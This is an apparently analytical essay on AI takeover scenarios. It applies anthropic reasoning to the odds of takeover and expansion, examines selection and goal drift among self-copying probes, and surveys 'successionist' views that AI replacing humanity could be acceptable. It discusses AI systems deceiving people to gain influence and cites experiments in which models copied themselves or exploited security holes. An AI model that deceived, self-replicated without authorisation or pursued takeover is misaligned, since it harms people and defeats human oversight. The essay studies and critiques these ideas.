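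Pereira argues for counting AI minds and giving them more weight than ours. He notes that animals with some degree of consciousness vastly outnumber people, so humans aren't typical observers even on Earth today. He proposes weighting each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it, so a human counts for much more than a mouse. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of Earth's surface than land, although there are more countries than oceans.

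By the same rule, a superintelligent AI would count for much more than a human. Pereira means an AI at least as far above the cleverest person in intelligence as that person is above a mouse. He expects that if anyone builds one, either many others will follow or a single one will grow enormous, and these minds will then account for nearly all conscious experience. Since we should expect to be fairly typical, he concludes that such AIs will probably never exist in large numbers. In the example above, if each AI mind counted as much as a million humans, the odds against takeover would rise from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰.

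Nobody can yet measure the size of a mind, though Pereira hopes that a theory of consciousness might provide a scale. The bigger problem is that he weights observers by the size of their minds because humans would be untypical otherwise, and then uses the claim that we are typical as evidence against AI. Someone could instead conclude from the number of mice that we aren't typical.

The argument also depends on AI minds being conscious. If they aren't, they have no experiences that we could have had instead of our own, and they don't belong in a class of conscious observers. John Searle claimed that no digital computer can really understand anything. Pereira replies that single neurons don't either, and that engineers might build a conscious AI by copying how the brain works.

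But even a small doubt about whether the AIs in the example would be conscious reverses his conclusion. Suppose you are 99% sure that they would be. In the other 1% of cases, a takeover leaves only humans in the class, and you are certain to be among the first 10¹¹. Your chance of being this early, given a takeover, is therefore about 1%, a thousand times the chance without one. The odds are now a thousand to one in favour of takeover, and nearly all of the probability of takeover is on machines that aren't conscious. To get odds against takeover, you would have to be more than 99.999% sure that the AIs would be conscious. It is also hard to believe that anyone could learn whether machines have experiences by counting births.

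Another reason to leave AIs out is that they would presumably know that they are AIs. The people with emeralds don't know which century they live in, but you know that you are human. If the class includes only observers who share all your evidence, everyone in it is an early human in both futures, and the odds stay even.

Neal uses Bostrom's problem of freak observers to explain a drawback of such a narrow class. In a large enough universe, each possible misleading result of every experiment will be seen by someone. If your class contains only people who got the same result as you, then your result was certain under every theory and can't support any of them. A usable class therefore has to include some observers who know that they aren't you, and it is unclear how far to widen it.

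Neal objects that the Doomsday Argument's answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. Bostrom compares this choice to choosing a prior probability, which most people who use Bayesian methods accept as partly subjective. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement. That seems right to me, because someone who decides that AIs are part of "us" in a moral or historical sense has learned nothing new about whether an AI will take over.

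Neal would give up both SSA and SIA. He proposes that you condition only on the fact that somebody with all your memories exists. In the example, history up to now is the same in both futures, so somebody with your memories is equally likely to exist in each, and the odds again stay even.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, defends the Doomsday Argument and thinks having several reference classes does no harm. He compares birth order to latitude. If he knew only how many Scots were born south of him, he could estimate how many were born north of him, and he could do the same for Europeans or for everyone on Earth. Each class gives a reasonable estimate of its own size. But he warns against drawing the boundary at a landmark chosen afterwards, such as the invention of nuclear weapons or, one day, of strong AI.

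This works less well when the classes are used to estimate the probability of the same event. Suppose we add sudden extinction without AI to the two futures in the example and give all three the same prior probability. With only humans in the class, takeover and sudden extinction each end up at about 50%. With AI minds in the class, sudden extinction gets nearly all the probability and takeover almost none. Both classes make a bad outcome for humans likely, but they give very different probabilities of AI takeover.

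### The filter and an expansion from Earth

SIA made no difference in the example because both futures had the same number of people in our situation. It can make a large difference when the hypotheses imply different numbers of civilisations that have reached our stage. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA, combined with the Great Filter, makes an expansion from Earth much less likely.

If an AI from Earth is about to fill the galaxies around us, the whole filter lies behind us and civilisations like ours are extremely rare. If the filter lies ahead, there may be many such civilisations, all of which fail to expand. SIA gives more weight to the case with more of them.

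Suppose there are ten billion suitable planets near enough for their machines to have reached us. On one hypothesis, only one of them produces a civilisation, ours, and it goes on to expand. On the other, one in ten thousand produces a civilisation, so there are a million civilisations, each with less than a one in a million chance of expanding. The sky looks empty either way, but the second hypothesis puts a million times as many people in our situation, so SIA favours it by a million to one.

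An AI takeover followed by expansion gets past the filter just as peaceful human settlement would, so the argument counts equally against both. It gives no reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone and then stop running when the power stations fail, because a civilisation that ends this way doesn't expand.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a similar result with a model of expanding spheres. They separate γ, the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, from q, the share of them that go on to expand. The number of observers in our situation is then proportional to

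γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where v is the speed of expansion and s depends on how much space and time there has been for expansions to begin. The exponential is the share of the universe that is still empty. Nobody knows γ to within dozens of orders of magnitude, so they treat each order as equally likely and add up the results. That leaves a weight of 1/(qv³s). In other words, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q itself. If you thought it equally likely that one civilisation in ten expands and that one in a thousand does, you should now favour one in a thousand by a hundred to one.

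If expansion requires several independent successes, the same division applies to each. For example, an AI might need to keep its factories running without people and build probes that survive the trip. Olson and Ord find that the estimate for every step should fall, provided all civilisations face the same obstacles.

The division by v³ has an even stronger effect. Someone who is evenly split between top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed should become 99.9% confident of the lower one. Olson and Ord treat this prediction as a test. If fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, something is wrong with their model or with SIA, and their pessimism about expansion loses its support. A launch from Earth would also return the estimate of q to its original value, but by then the information would be of little use to people on Earth.

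Simpson claims that a form of the Doomsday Argument survives SIA, and he puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.2% a year for the coming century. He imagines a million balls, which stand for observers, spread over an unknown number of urns, which stand for the planets they come from. The balls in each urn are numbered from 1. You draw a ball marked 20. If the urns are small, there must be many of them, and so many balls marked 20. Your draw therefore makes small urns more likely.

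Unlike the worked example, Simpson's argument fixes the total number of observers regardless of how large civilisations become, so small civilisations must be more numerous. If an AI takeover gives each civilisation 10³⁰ minds instead of 10¹⁶, there are 10¹⁴ times fewer civilisations, which restores the full odds against takeover. But if we fix the number of planets where people evolve, which surely doesn't depend on what their AIs do afterwards, the odds stay even.

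### Why Kipping's result points the other way

Kipping also applies SIA and gets a result that seems to favour expansion. His formula for the filled share of the universe can be shortened to 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the spawn rate and k collects everything else. He assumes that observers like us appear in proportion to λ, because whatever makes civilisations common also makes waves common. The number of observers now living in empty regions is then proportional to

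λ × e^(−kλ)

which is largest when kλ = 1, or when machines have filled about 63% of the universe. A lower rate means few civilisations, and a higher one leaves few places for them.

The disagreement with Grace comes mainly from the assumption about λ. By tying observers to waves, Kipping fixes the share of civilisations that expand, which Grace and Olson and Ord allow to vary. Suppose two universes each have one wave for every million galaxies. If every civilisation starts a wave in the first, but only one in a thousand does in the second, then the second has a thousand times as many civilisations. Machines have filled the same share of both universes, but the second has a thousand times as many people in our situation, so SIA favours it accordingly.

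They also address different questions. Kipping's result concerns whether machines have spread from anywhere, while Grace's concerns whether they are about to spread from Earth. Both can be right if expansions are fairly common across the universe but very few civilisations start one. This is the case in the simulated world that best fits our observations in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. In that world, expanding civilisations already control about 22% of the observable universe, but only 2.5% of civilisations like ours start expanding. If Earth did start an expansion, it would get about a thousandth of the territory we could otherwise affect.

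It is easy to read too much into the 63%, because it is the highest point of a broad curve and Kipping calculates it with the speed, the starting date and the present moment held fixed. Olson had already combined SIA with a prior that treats each order of magnitude of the rate as equally likely, in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). With that combination, the filled share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

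Olson also calculates that, under SIA, the chance that we should be able to see at least one expanding civilisation is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The chance stays above 50% for speeds up to about 80% of light speed. Astronomers have seen none, so either expansion is very fast, or it is hard to notice, or SIA is the wrong rule. Olson considers SIA the weakest assumption.

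### People who only seem to be early

The calculations so far have assumed that everyone who seems to live before the age of AI really does. But an AI with a galaxy's worth of computers could simulate people who believe they live in the early twenty-first century. Under SIA, those people count as observers in our situation, and they exist only if some expansion succeeded.

Suppose one in a trillion of the 10³⁰ AI minds in the worked example is a simulated human of our time. There are then 10¹⁸ simulated humans and 10¹¹ real ones, so SIA now favours takeover by ten million to one. Grace's argument also reverses. A million civilisations that never expand, with 10¹¹ people each, contain 10¹⁷ people in our situation, while a single civilisation that expands and runs these simulations contains ten times as many.

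An AI with no interest in history might still have a reason to run simulations. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that expanding civilisations could simulate others to learn what kinds of rivals they are likely to meet. Pereira is more doubtful, because no computer can simulate a universe as complex as its own in real time. A computer that used most of its power to simulate people would have little left for their surroundings, and he sees no sign that our surroundings lack detail.

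If the reply works, nearly everyone in our situation would be simulated, and the takeover would have happened outside the simulation. That would be good evidence that some AI somewhere has a great many computers, but very weak evidence about whether an AI on the Earth we see could reach other galaxies, since those galaxies might exist only as images in our sky.

### How far to move an estimate

Both assumptions can lead to far too much confidence. Suppose one theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species, another predicts ten, and the ordinary evidence is evenly balanced. Neal describes a "presumptuous philosopher" who accepts SIA, favours the first theory by a trillion to one, and dismisses any experiment against it as probably mistaken. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* raises the related problem that SIA seems to make an infinite universe infinitely more probable than any finite one. Olson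 and Ord avoid this problem by counting observers per unit of volume.

SSA with a wide reference class also leads to overconfident conclusions. Lacki points out that someone who took the Doomsday Argument seriously and then discovered a society spanning a galaxy would have to conclude that scientists had faked the data. He also argues that the reasoning leads to solipsism, because the fewer other conscious beings there are, the less surprising it is to be you.

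Part of the disagreement may not matter for decisions. Under SIA, a world where only a small share q of civilisations expand gains weight in proportion to 1/q, but only a share q of the people in our situation can then affect what happens to the galaxies. These two factors cancel for someone who cares about the far future and thinks of their choice as being made by everyone in the same position. When the Center on Long-Term Risk weights worlds by how much such a choice would affect, its leading example is a world where about 90% of civilisations like ours expand, rather than 2.5%.

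For beliefs, a sensible approach is to let each argument influence you only as much as you trust its method. Suppose the evidence about AI goals and engineering gives you a 30% chance that an AI from Earth will take over and expand. You put 70% of your confidence in methods that leave this chance unchanged, 20% in methods that lower it to nearly zero, and 10% in SSA with only humans in the class, which raises it to nearly 100%. I would give the methods that lower it a larger share than the one that raises it because Grace's argument doesn't depend on a reference class. The result is 21% + 0% + 10%, or about 31%. If you reject the humans-only class and move its share to the methods that change nothing, the result is about 24%.

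This sum comes out almost the same whether an argument gives odds of a thousand to one or 10¹⁴ to one. The choice of observers can reasonably move an estimate by several percentage points, and a good experiment on whether machines can build copies of themselves from raw rock could easily move it further.

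## Work out which machines would hold the territory in the long run

The AI that takes over Earth may have little in common with the machines around distant stars a million years later. Many rounds of copying would happen in between, and something could change in each one. A copy might contain an error, a remote colony might rewrite its own goals, or a rival's probes might get there first. Natural selection turns small changes in living things into large ones. Whether it would do the same to machines depends on how they copy themselves and whether anyone controls the copying.

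### Three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. Frost can kill nine tenths of a field of cloned potatoes without changing the variety, because the survivors have the same genes as the dead.

Machines might not vary at all, since two digital copies can match exactly. Any variation would have to come from uncorrected copying errors, from several AIs launching different designs, or from machines that change themselves on purpose.

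Inheritance is far more reliable in machines than in animals. This makes new variants rare, but it also preserves any that arise. For example, a probe that copied itself faster would pass on its speed in full.

Whether some probes make more copies of themselves than others depends mostly on who decides where probes go. If a central plan assigns each probe one star and requires it to make two copies, a probe able to make three has no advantage unless it breaks the plan. If any probe may take any free star, the probes that copy themselves faster end up with more stars.

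### AI systems as an evolving population

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do best. He expects competition among companies and armies to favor systems that are good at gaining influence, including by deceiving people.

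In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that selection among AI systems is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people decide which systems get copied. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without supervision and competed under natural selection.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, humans choose the criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI could evolve unusually fast because it can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. A blacksmith's child has to learn the trade from the beginning, but a probe that finds a better way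 to smelt iron can give the method to all its copies.

The two sides disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or got onto other computers by exploiting security holes. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that a deployed model has nothing to gain from its apparent deceptions, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deceptions succeed. Copying alone doesn't amount to evolution, and Müller and colleagues accept that the behavior they describe is not yet a result of evolution. Their dispute with Boudry about the next ten years hardly matters for a forecast about the next million.

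Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. There would be no regulators after a takeover, but an AI that wanted its goals to last would have the same reason to check how evolvable its own probes were. Müller and colleagues point out that people who breed AI systems can judge a complex one only by its behaviour and may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. An AI that kept redesigning its probes could miss such failures too. The risk would be much lower if it sent out exact copies of a design it had tested for centuries.

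### One AI with locked-in goals

Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities among future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Coordination would be strongest if a single AI controlled every launch and locked in its goals for a very long time.

Such an AI risks value drift, the gradual change of goals across copies, generations or time. Human institutions drift because founders die and their successors have different ideas. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent this. Computers can store a detailed set of goals, error-correcting codes can keep the record accurate, and copies in many places can protect it against local disasters. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt an institution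 built this way.

How accurate the copying has to be depends on the number of generations. If each copy has a chance u of containing a change that nobody corrects, the chance that a line of descent is still intact after n generations is

(1 − u)ⁿ

Producing a probe for every star in the Milky Way takes 37 doublings. If u, the chance that a copy's instructions are altered at each doubling, is 1%, about 31% of the final probes would carry altered instructions. If u is one in a million, about 0.004% would.

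Even at the second figure, a few probes could rebel, because there are 137 billion final probes. About 5 million of them would carry a change, or one for every 27,000 intact ones. Most changes would do nothing or break the probe. If one change made a single probe and its descendants leave 1% more copies per generation than the others, they would need about 2,600 generations to match the others in number, starting from one probe among 137 billion. The galaxy would be full after 37 generations.

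An AI could also do much better than one in a million. It could attach a fingerprint of 256 binary digits, calculated from the full set of instructions, and design every new probe to start only if the fingerprint matched. A random change would pass this check about once in 10⁷⁷ tries, while producing a probe for every star in the reachable universe would take only about 4 × 10²¹ copies.

Random errors in a stored file are therefore the AI's smallest problem. Its goals may not have a separate file, because a trained AI stores them in the same billions of numbers as everything else it knows. If a probe keeps learning, those numbers have to change, and an error-correcting code can't distinguish useful learning from a change in the probe's goals. *The Control Problem* similarly objects that people credit error correction with a "magical quality" across levels of a system where it offers no such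 protection. For example, courts can completely change how they read a law even if a library preserves every letter of it.

One remedy is to keep an unaltered copy of the original AI at every colony and wake it from time to time to judge whether its successors still want what it wanted. But the copy would have to understand its successors to judge them, and after a million years of further science they could probably fool it. An AI that valued stability above everything might instead forbid most learning after launch and accept probes that are merely good enough.

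The fixed design would then be a weakness if the probes met a cleverer rival. Intelligent action by such a rival is one of the things that could end a lock-in, so a locked-in AI might reasonably allow some learning to guard against it. The more likely it thinks such a meeting is, the more drift it would risk for better defences.

### Several AIs that divide space

Several AIs might share power after a takeover and agree on who gets which galaxies, because racing for them would waste resources. Suppose two equally strong AIs each want as many stars as possible. If they race, they burn a fifth of the stars as fuel, and each has an even chance of getting all the rest. Each can then expect 40% of the stars on average, whereas a peaceful split gives each 50%.

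If the agreement holds, neither of them gains territory by copying itself faster, and in the far future the territory is still divided between their two sets of goals in the proportions they agreed at the start. Those proportions would probably reflect bargaining power on Earth, so an AI that controlled most of the launch sites could demand most of the galaxies.

Enforcing the agreement is harder than reaching it. While all the parties are in the solar system, messages between them take hours at most, and they can inspect one another's factories and launchers. After launch, light-speed delay makes supervision almost useless. If a probe leaves at 99% of light speed, a recall order sent a year later takes 99 years to catch up with it, and one sent 10,000 years later takes nearly a million years.

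Slower probes are much easier to govern because orders can catch up with them sooner. If a probe travels at a tenth of light speed, an order sent at light speed a year after launch reaches it in about six weeks. In the discussion of *Relativistic Colonization*, an essay about racing probes, its author therefore expects coordination to be much easier if nothing can travel close to the speed of light.

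Distant colonies can't share a government either. If a colony in Andromeda discovers that a neighbour is seizing extra stars and asks for instructions from the Milky Way, the answer takes five million years to arrive. The neighbour could have overrun Andromeda by then, even travelling at a tenth of light speed.

The probes therefore have to carry the means of enforcement with them. The AIs could design a probe together, examine every part of it before launch, and instruct it to divide the territory as agreed and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. This arrangement lasts only as long as the probes keep those instructions, so it depends on stable goals as much as a single AI's plan does. Its one advantage is that the expansion of space will eventually carry separate groups of galaxies so far apart that nobody can cross the border between them.

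### An open race

Economist Robin Hanson has worked out what might happen if nobody can enforce a division. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that whoever lands at a star first keeps it. He calls the craft that found colonies seeds. The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, if the stars ahead are free, is

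G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the flight. If G is below 1, the line dies out.

Competition pushes G down to exactly 1 at the front. A colony might start with the resources for one seed and double them every ten years. Its seeds fly 500 light years at nearly the speed of light, and one in a thousand survives. After 100 years the colony can build about a thousand seeds and expect one success. If it waits another century, it can build a million and expect about a thousand successes, but they all arrive a hundred years later. By then, colonies that launched at the first opportunity have already taken the nearest stars, and the descendants of the colony that waited fall further behind with every hop.

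The same competition affects how colonists build their seeds. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. Danger compounds with distance, so halving the risk per light year reduces the number of seeds a colony needs to its square root.

In an earlier essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson suggested that colonists who travel slowly or decline to copy themselves end up outnumbered. In his model, very few colonists remain behind the front, and those who do are hurrying to catch up, so huge amounts of material there go unused. If he is right, machines could pass through nearly every galaxy and still leave most stars unoccupied.

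*Relativistic Colonization* predicts more waste. In its scenario, probes gather material in flight, use part of it to go faster, and throw the rest backwards, where later arrivals can hardly use it. Reaching 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy as reaching 99%, and saves about 9,100 years on a trip of a million light years. Nobody would use that much extra energy to reach an empty galaxy sooner unless someone else might get there first. A commenter on the essay doubts that the method would work, because a probe would need a great deal of energy to bring the material up to its own speed.

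### How many generations the race lasts

The effects of selection take time to build up. If two kinds of machine start in equal numbers and one leaves 1% more surviving copies per generation, it will outnumber the other by a factor of 1.01ⁿ after n generations.

| Generations | What they would achieve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | one probe for every star in the Milky Way, doubling each time | 1.4 to 1 |
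| 71 | one probe for every star in the reachable universe, doubling each time | 2 to 1 |
| 100 | crossing the Milky Way in hops of 1,000 light years | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 | crossing it in hops of 100 light years | 21,000 to 1 |
| 20,000 | crossing it in hops of 5 light years | about 10⁸⁶ to 1 |

If the population doubles freely, it runs out of stars before a 1% advantage amounts to much. A thousand doublings would require a 302-digit number of stars. The larger ratios can arise only at a moving front, where many generations pass but the population grows slowly because most seeds die or reach targets that are already taken. *Space races* likewise contrasts short hops, which allow many generations of selection, with long-range launches, which allow few. An AI that wanted to limit selection among its own probes could therefore send them directly to distant targets.

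Once every star is claimed, a machine can make more copies of itself only by taking a star from another machine. If defenders usually win, the shares stay at whatever ratio they had reached, such as 21,000 to 1. If attackers usually win, selection continues but favors skill in fighting rather than speed.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that uncontrolled competition could eliminate everything people care about. Agents that spend part of their resources on play, art or friendship would be outcompeted by agents that only work and copy themselves. Even consciousness might disappear if unconscious machinery could do the same jobs using fewer resources. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which agents multiply.

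### Why patient machines can keep up

A good reply to this pessimism, at least for space, is that an agent can win territory first and later use it for what it values.

Suppose two fleets set out at the same moment from neighbouring stars. One aims only to expand, and the other eventually wants to turn its stars into places where people lead happy lives. Until every reachable galaxy is claimed, the second fleet can do exactly what the first does, except that its probes must also carry a record of their purpose. Any probe needs an enormous library of maps and designs, so the record might add a billionth to its data and slow it by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, the second fleet would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four light days. Even this handicap would eventually decide the race if the supply of unclaimed galaxies were endless, but the expansion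 of space limits how far the fleets can go, so the gap stays too small to matter.

An AI loses territory if it spends resources on its goals while it is still expanding. If the frontier colony that doubles its resources every ten years sets aside 1% of them for paperclips before it launches, it needs 53 extra days to gather the resources for its seeds. On a journey of 10 billion light years in hops of 500 light years, these delays add up to nearly 3 million years, and a rival that avoided them would take everything ahead of it. An AI that refuses to damage worlds with life on them might face similar delays.

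The patient fleet has to keep its resolve for billions of years, but self-control is much easier to build into a probe than to find in a person. Hanson also finds that colonists in a long-running wave will be infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the wave, so a race might well reward patience.

A probe that lost its record of what it was for would fly only a trillionth faster, so selection would hardly favour the loss. Selection wouldn't protect the record either, because a probe with a corrupted record flies just as well. Whether the fleet still has an intact record when the race ends therefore depends on error correction, as it does for the single AI.

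The reply also assumes that the fleet can keep what it wins. If every star needs a garrison as strong as any attacker, defence could absorb most of the resources the fleet was saving. But distance favours the defender, because an attacker has to carry its weapons across light years and then slow down to stop, while the defender can use the resources of a whole star.

Jim Buhler's "grabby values selection" thesis says that the values that most promote expansion should be overrepresented among those that end up controlling space, both because they win out within each civilisation and because civilisations that hold them get more territory. This seems right for some contrasts. Impatient AIs, AIs with small local goals and AIs that dislike touching wild stars would all fall behind. But between two patient AIs with open-ended goals, selection for expansion would favour neither by much. A fleet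 that will eventually make paperclips travels as fast as one that will eventually make people happy, so chance or an early start would decide which gets more territory.

### One purpose, many minds

The patient fleet might still be, in effect, a single mind controlling billions of bodies. According to a recent argument about instrumental convergence, this is unlikely whatever the first AI wanted.

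Paperclips can't protect themselves, so an AI that wants to keep them needs flexible intelligence to guard them against unforeseen threats. Messages travel too slowly for a central mind to guard every region, so each region needs its own mind. Regions also differ, and a mind that keeps only the knowledge it needs locally takes fewer resources to run than one that knows everything. Over time the minds' experiences, beliefs and decisions would diverge, so even a paperclip maximiser would fill space with distinct individuals.

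The number of minds depends on how urgent the threats are. If a mind has to receive a warning and get an order back within a second, it can guard a region 150,000 kilometres in radius, less than half the distance to the Moon. If an hour is soon enough, one mind near the Sun could guard everything out past the asteroid belt. No mind could guard two stars against anything that develops in less than several years. This is a fairly strong argument for putting at least one capable mind at every star worth defending.

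Critics accept that there might be many minds but doubt that this should comfort anyone. The minds might feel nothing, or they might be permanently anxious because anxiety makes them better guards. Defenders reply that consciousness, and something like fun, probably help a mind make good decisions, so a competent designer would include them. They add that it isn't clear what would count as torment in a mind built quite differently from ours, but it is equally unclear what would count as fun.

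A further objection is that the first AI would have to keep all these independent minds wanting paperclips, which is the problem its own makers failed to solve. If it succeeded, the minds would differ in what they know and how they act, but not in what they ultimately want. Defenders compare them to identical twins, who are two people even if they have exactly the same values. This is a fair reason to count the minds separately, but a weaker reason to expect the variety that people hope for when they imagine a universe full of life, because twins can change their values and these minds would be under constant pressure not to.

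If the first AI fails to keep its colonies' goals the same, selection can act on the differences. Some colonies might then stop guarding paperclips and start competing for stars. The more freedom the AI gives its guards to deal with surprises, the harder it is to rule this out.

It could reduce the risk by keeping most of the guards switched off until a sensor detected something unusual. Each star would still have its own mind, but nearly all of these minds would be off at any given moment.

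## Decide whom "we" includes

The machines that end up with most of the galaxies might be exact copies of the AI that took over, local guards with minds of their own, or the winners of a long race. Some people would see humans as a precursor of AI and regard any of these machines as a continuation of us.

People who hold this view don't all mean the same thing by it. Most combine a forecast about machines with a judgement about what is worth caring about.

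### Mind children and worthy successors

The best-known image of this view, machines as our children, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the extracts on organism.earth, he argues that human culture depends less and less on human bodies. Machines already store much of it, and they will eventually be able to maintain, copy and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec is forecasting that culture can outlive the genes that made it possible. By calling the machines progeny, he also makes a value judgement, that culture is the part of us that matters most.

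Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, writes that once robots can reason like people, humanity will have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. But under the arrangements he proposes, robots would have no vote and would pay the taxes that give every human a long, comfortable retirement. Humans who wanted to become far more powerful would have to renounce their legal standing as human beings and leave Earth with a severance payment. Moravec therefore keeps robots, his "mind children," out of the human community, along with any humans who join them.

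Moravec also expected machine minds to develop roughly as animal minds did, with seeing and moving first and human-level reasoning last, in the 2030s. Instead, AI systems learned to reason from enormous amounts of human writing while robots lagged behind. These systems therefore inherit more directly from people than he foresaw, though they inherit only what people wrote down.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, argues that succession is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four steps:

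1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because countries that agree on little else have sometimes banned something together, such as the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. AI is much more profitable than those chemicals, so this is only a partial answer. The conclusion is also broad. Sutton expects succession either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it, and many people would call the augmented humans "us" but not the AI.

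Sutton thinks people should be proud of giving rise to designed minds, and he says we can choose whether to count those minds as part of humanity. He adds that change should be voluntary, which a takeover is not. But in the *Wall Street Journal* essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he was asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity. He answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that wiping out humanity would probably be OK if humans really were holding the universe back. That is hard to reconcile with his view that change should be voluntary, since hardly anyone would volunteer to be wiped out.

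In the same essay, Patel compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaves. Few would, but parents also expect their children to live under the same laws as everybody else, and one family's children don't normally take over every other family's home. He draws the milder lesson that parents should try to give their children good values before the children have any power.

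Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, predicted a war over such machines in *The Artilect War* (2005), one that would kill billions. He calls machines vastly more intelligent than any human "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". The people who want to build them are Cosmists, and their opponents are Terrans. Cosmists think creating godlike minds is worth risking the human species. This reason doesn't require artilects to be our children, because they would be just as great if somebody else had built them.

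Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, makes the case for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held on the idea in New York, where he asked his audience to think of consciousness as a flame that humans currently carry and AI might carry further. The argument combines a forecast that machines could have richer experiences than ours and spread them more widely with a judgement that such experiences matter equally whoever has them. An AI that felt nothing and filled the galaxies with paperclips would therefore fail Faggella's test, as it would everyone else's.

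The astronomer Martin Rees sets a similar condition. According to the show notes for The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their successors. He thinks wasting the chance of a more diverse future would be worse than losing our species.

People now call the view successionism, a name that *Alignment and succession* credits to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. How common it is remains unclear. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, and Vox says the view is not fringe. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people hold it but that they have great influence. The journalist Jasmine Sun, interviewed by Qureshi, doubts that it is common inside the AI labs. These impressions can all be right, since attendance at an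 invitation-only event is weak evidence about the views of people who weren't there.

Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the view spreads because people who build AI and also fear it can stop feeling like villains if replacing humanity with AI is a noble goal. That may be true of some of them, but a comforting belief can still be correct, and a commenter points out that one could explain concern about AI safety in much the same way.

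*Alignment and succession* distinguishes two kinds of successionism. Control successionism is the view that humans should not steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be as good as ours or better. Someone could accept control successionism and still want humans to live happily under machine rule, while someone else could want humans to stay in charge of a population made up mostly of digital minds.

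### What a small share of history proves

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If machines go on for ten billion years, the human period so far comes to

300,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.003%

of the machine period. If those ten billion years were a single calendar year, our whole history would fit into about 16 minutes. People who make this comparison usually conclude that humans are a brief prelude and that the real story is about AI.

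But the fraction would be the same if humans stayed in charge. If our biological descendants ran civilisation for ten billion years, the first 300,000 years would still be a tiny part of history, and nobody would infer that those descendants had replaced us. So the fraction doesn't tell us whether a future continues humanity or ends it.

The fraction also depends on what one measures. If the machines think a million times faster than we do, their future lasts ten million billion subjective years and our share falls to 0.000000003%, but we are no more or less related to them. If duration decided whose history this is, it would already be the history of bacteria, which have existed for nearly all of the at least 3.5 billion years of life on Earth. Humans have existed for less than 0.01% of that time.

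Outnumbering people wouldn't make the machines part of "we" either. There are roughly 2.5 million ants for every person, but few people think this makes human history a minor part of the history of ants. Someone who wants to add up the welfare of every mind has a better reason to care about numbers, since a trillion happy machines might then matter more than a billion happy people, but that comparison is only about how much good a future contains.

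A short period can also strongly influence what follows. The convention that wrote the United States Constitution met for 116 days, about 0.13% of the time since. The years in which people decide what to build into the first powerful AI systems could have a similar influence on the next ten billion years. To that extent, the comparison gives humans more responsibility and is no reason to be indifferent to their disappearance.

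The human species as it is today won't be around for most of a very long future. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Even if no AI takes over, whoever lives in ten billion years will differ from us far more than we differ from the earliest mammals. Anyone who hopes that "we" will still exist then must mean something broader than *Homo sapiens*.

### Five meanings of "we"

"We" could mean the human species, or everything that came from humans and inherited something from them. It could also mean all minds of a certain kind, such as those that are conscious and can reason. Some people use it for everyone who holds certain values, and others for a community whose members accept one another.

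Four cases show how much it matters whom "we" includes. In the first, some humans upload themselves, meaning a machine scans their brains in enough detail to run them as software. In the second, an AI that learned from human writing takes charge because humans freely invite it to. In the third, the same AI takes charge by killing people who resist. In the fourth, an AI built by aliens arrives from another galaxy.

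| "We" means | Uploaded humans | AI that humans welcome | The same AI after a violent takeover | AI built by aliens |
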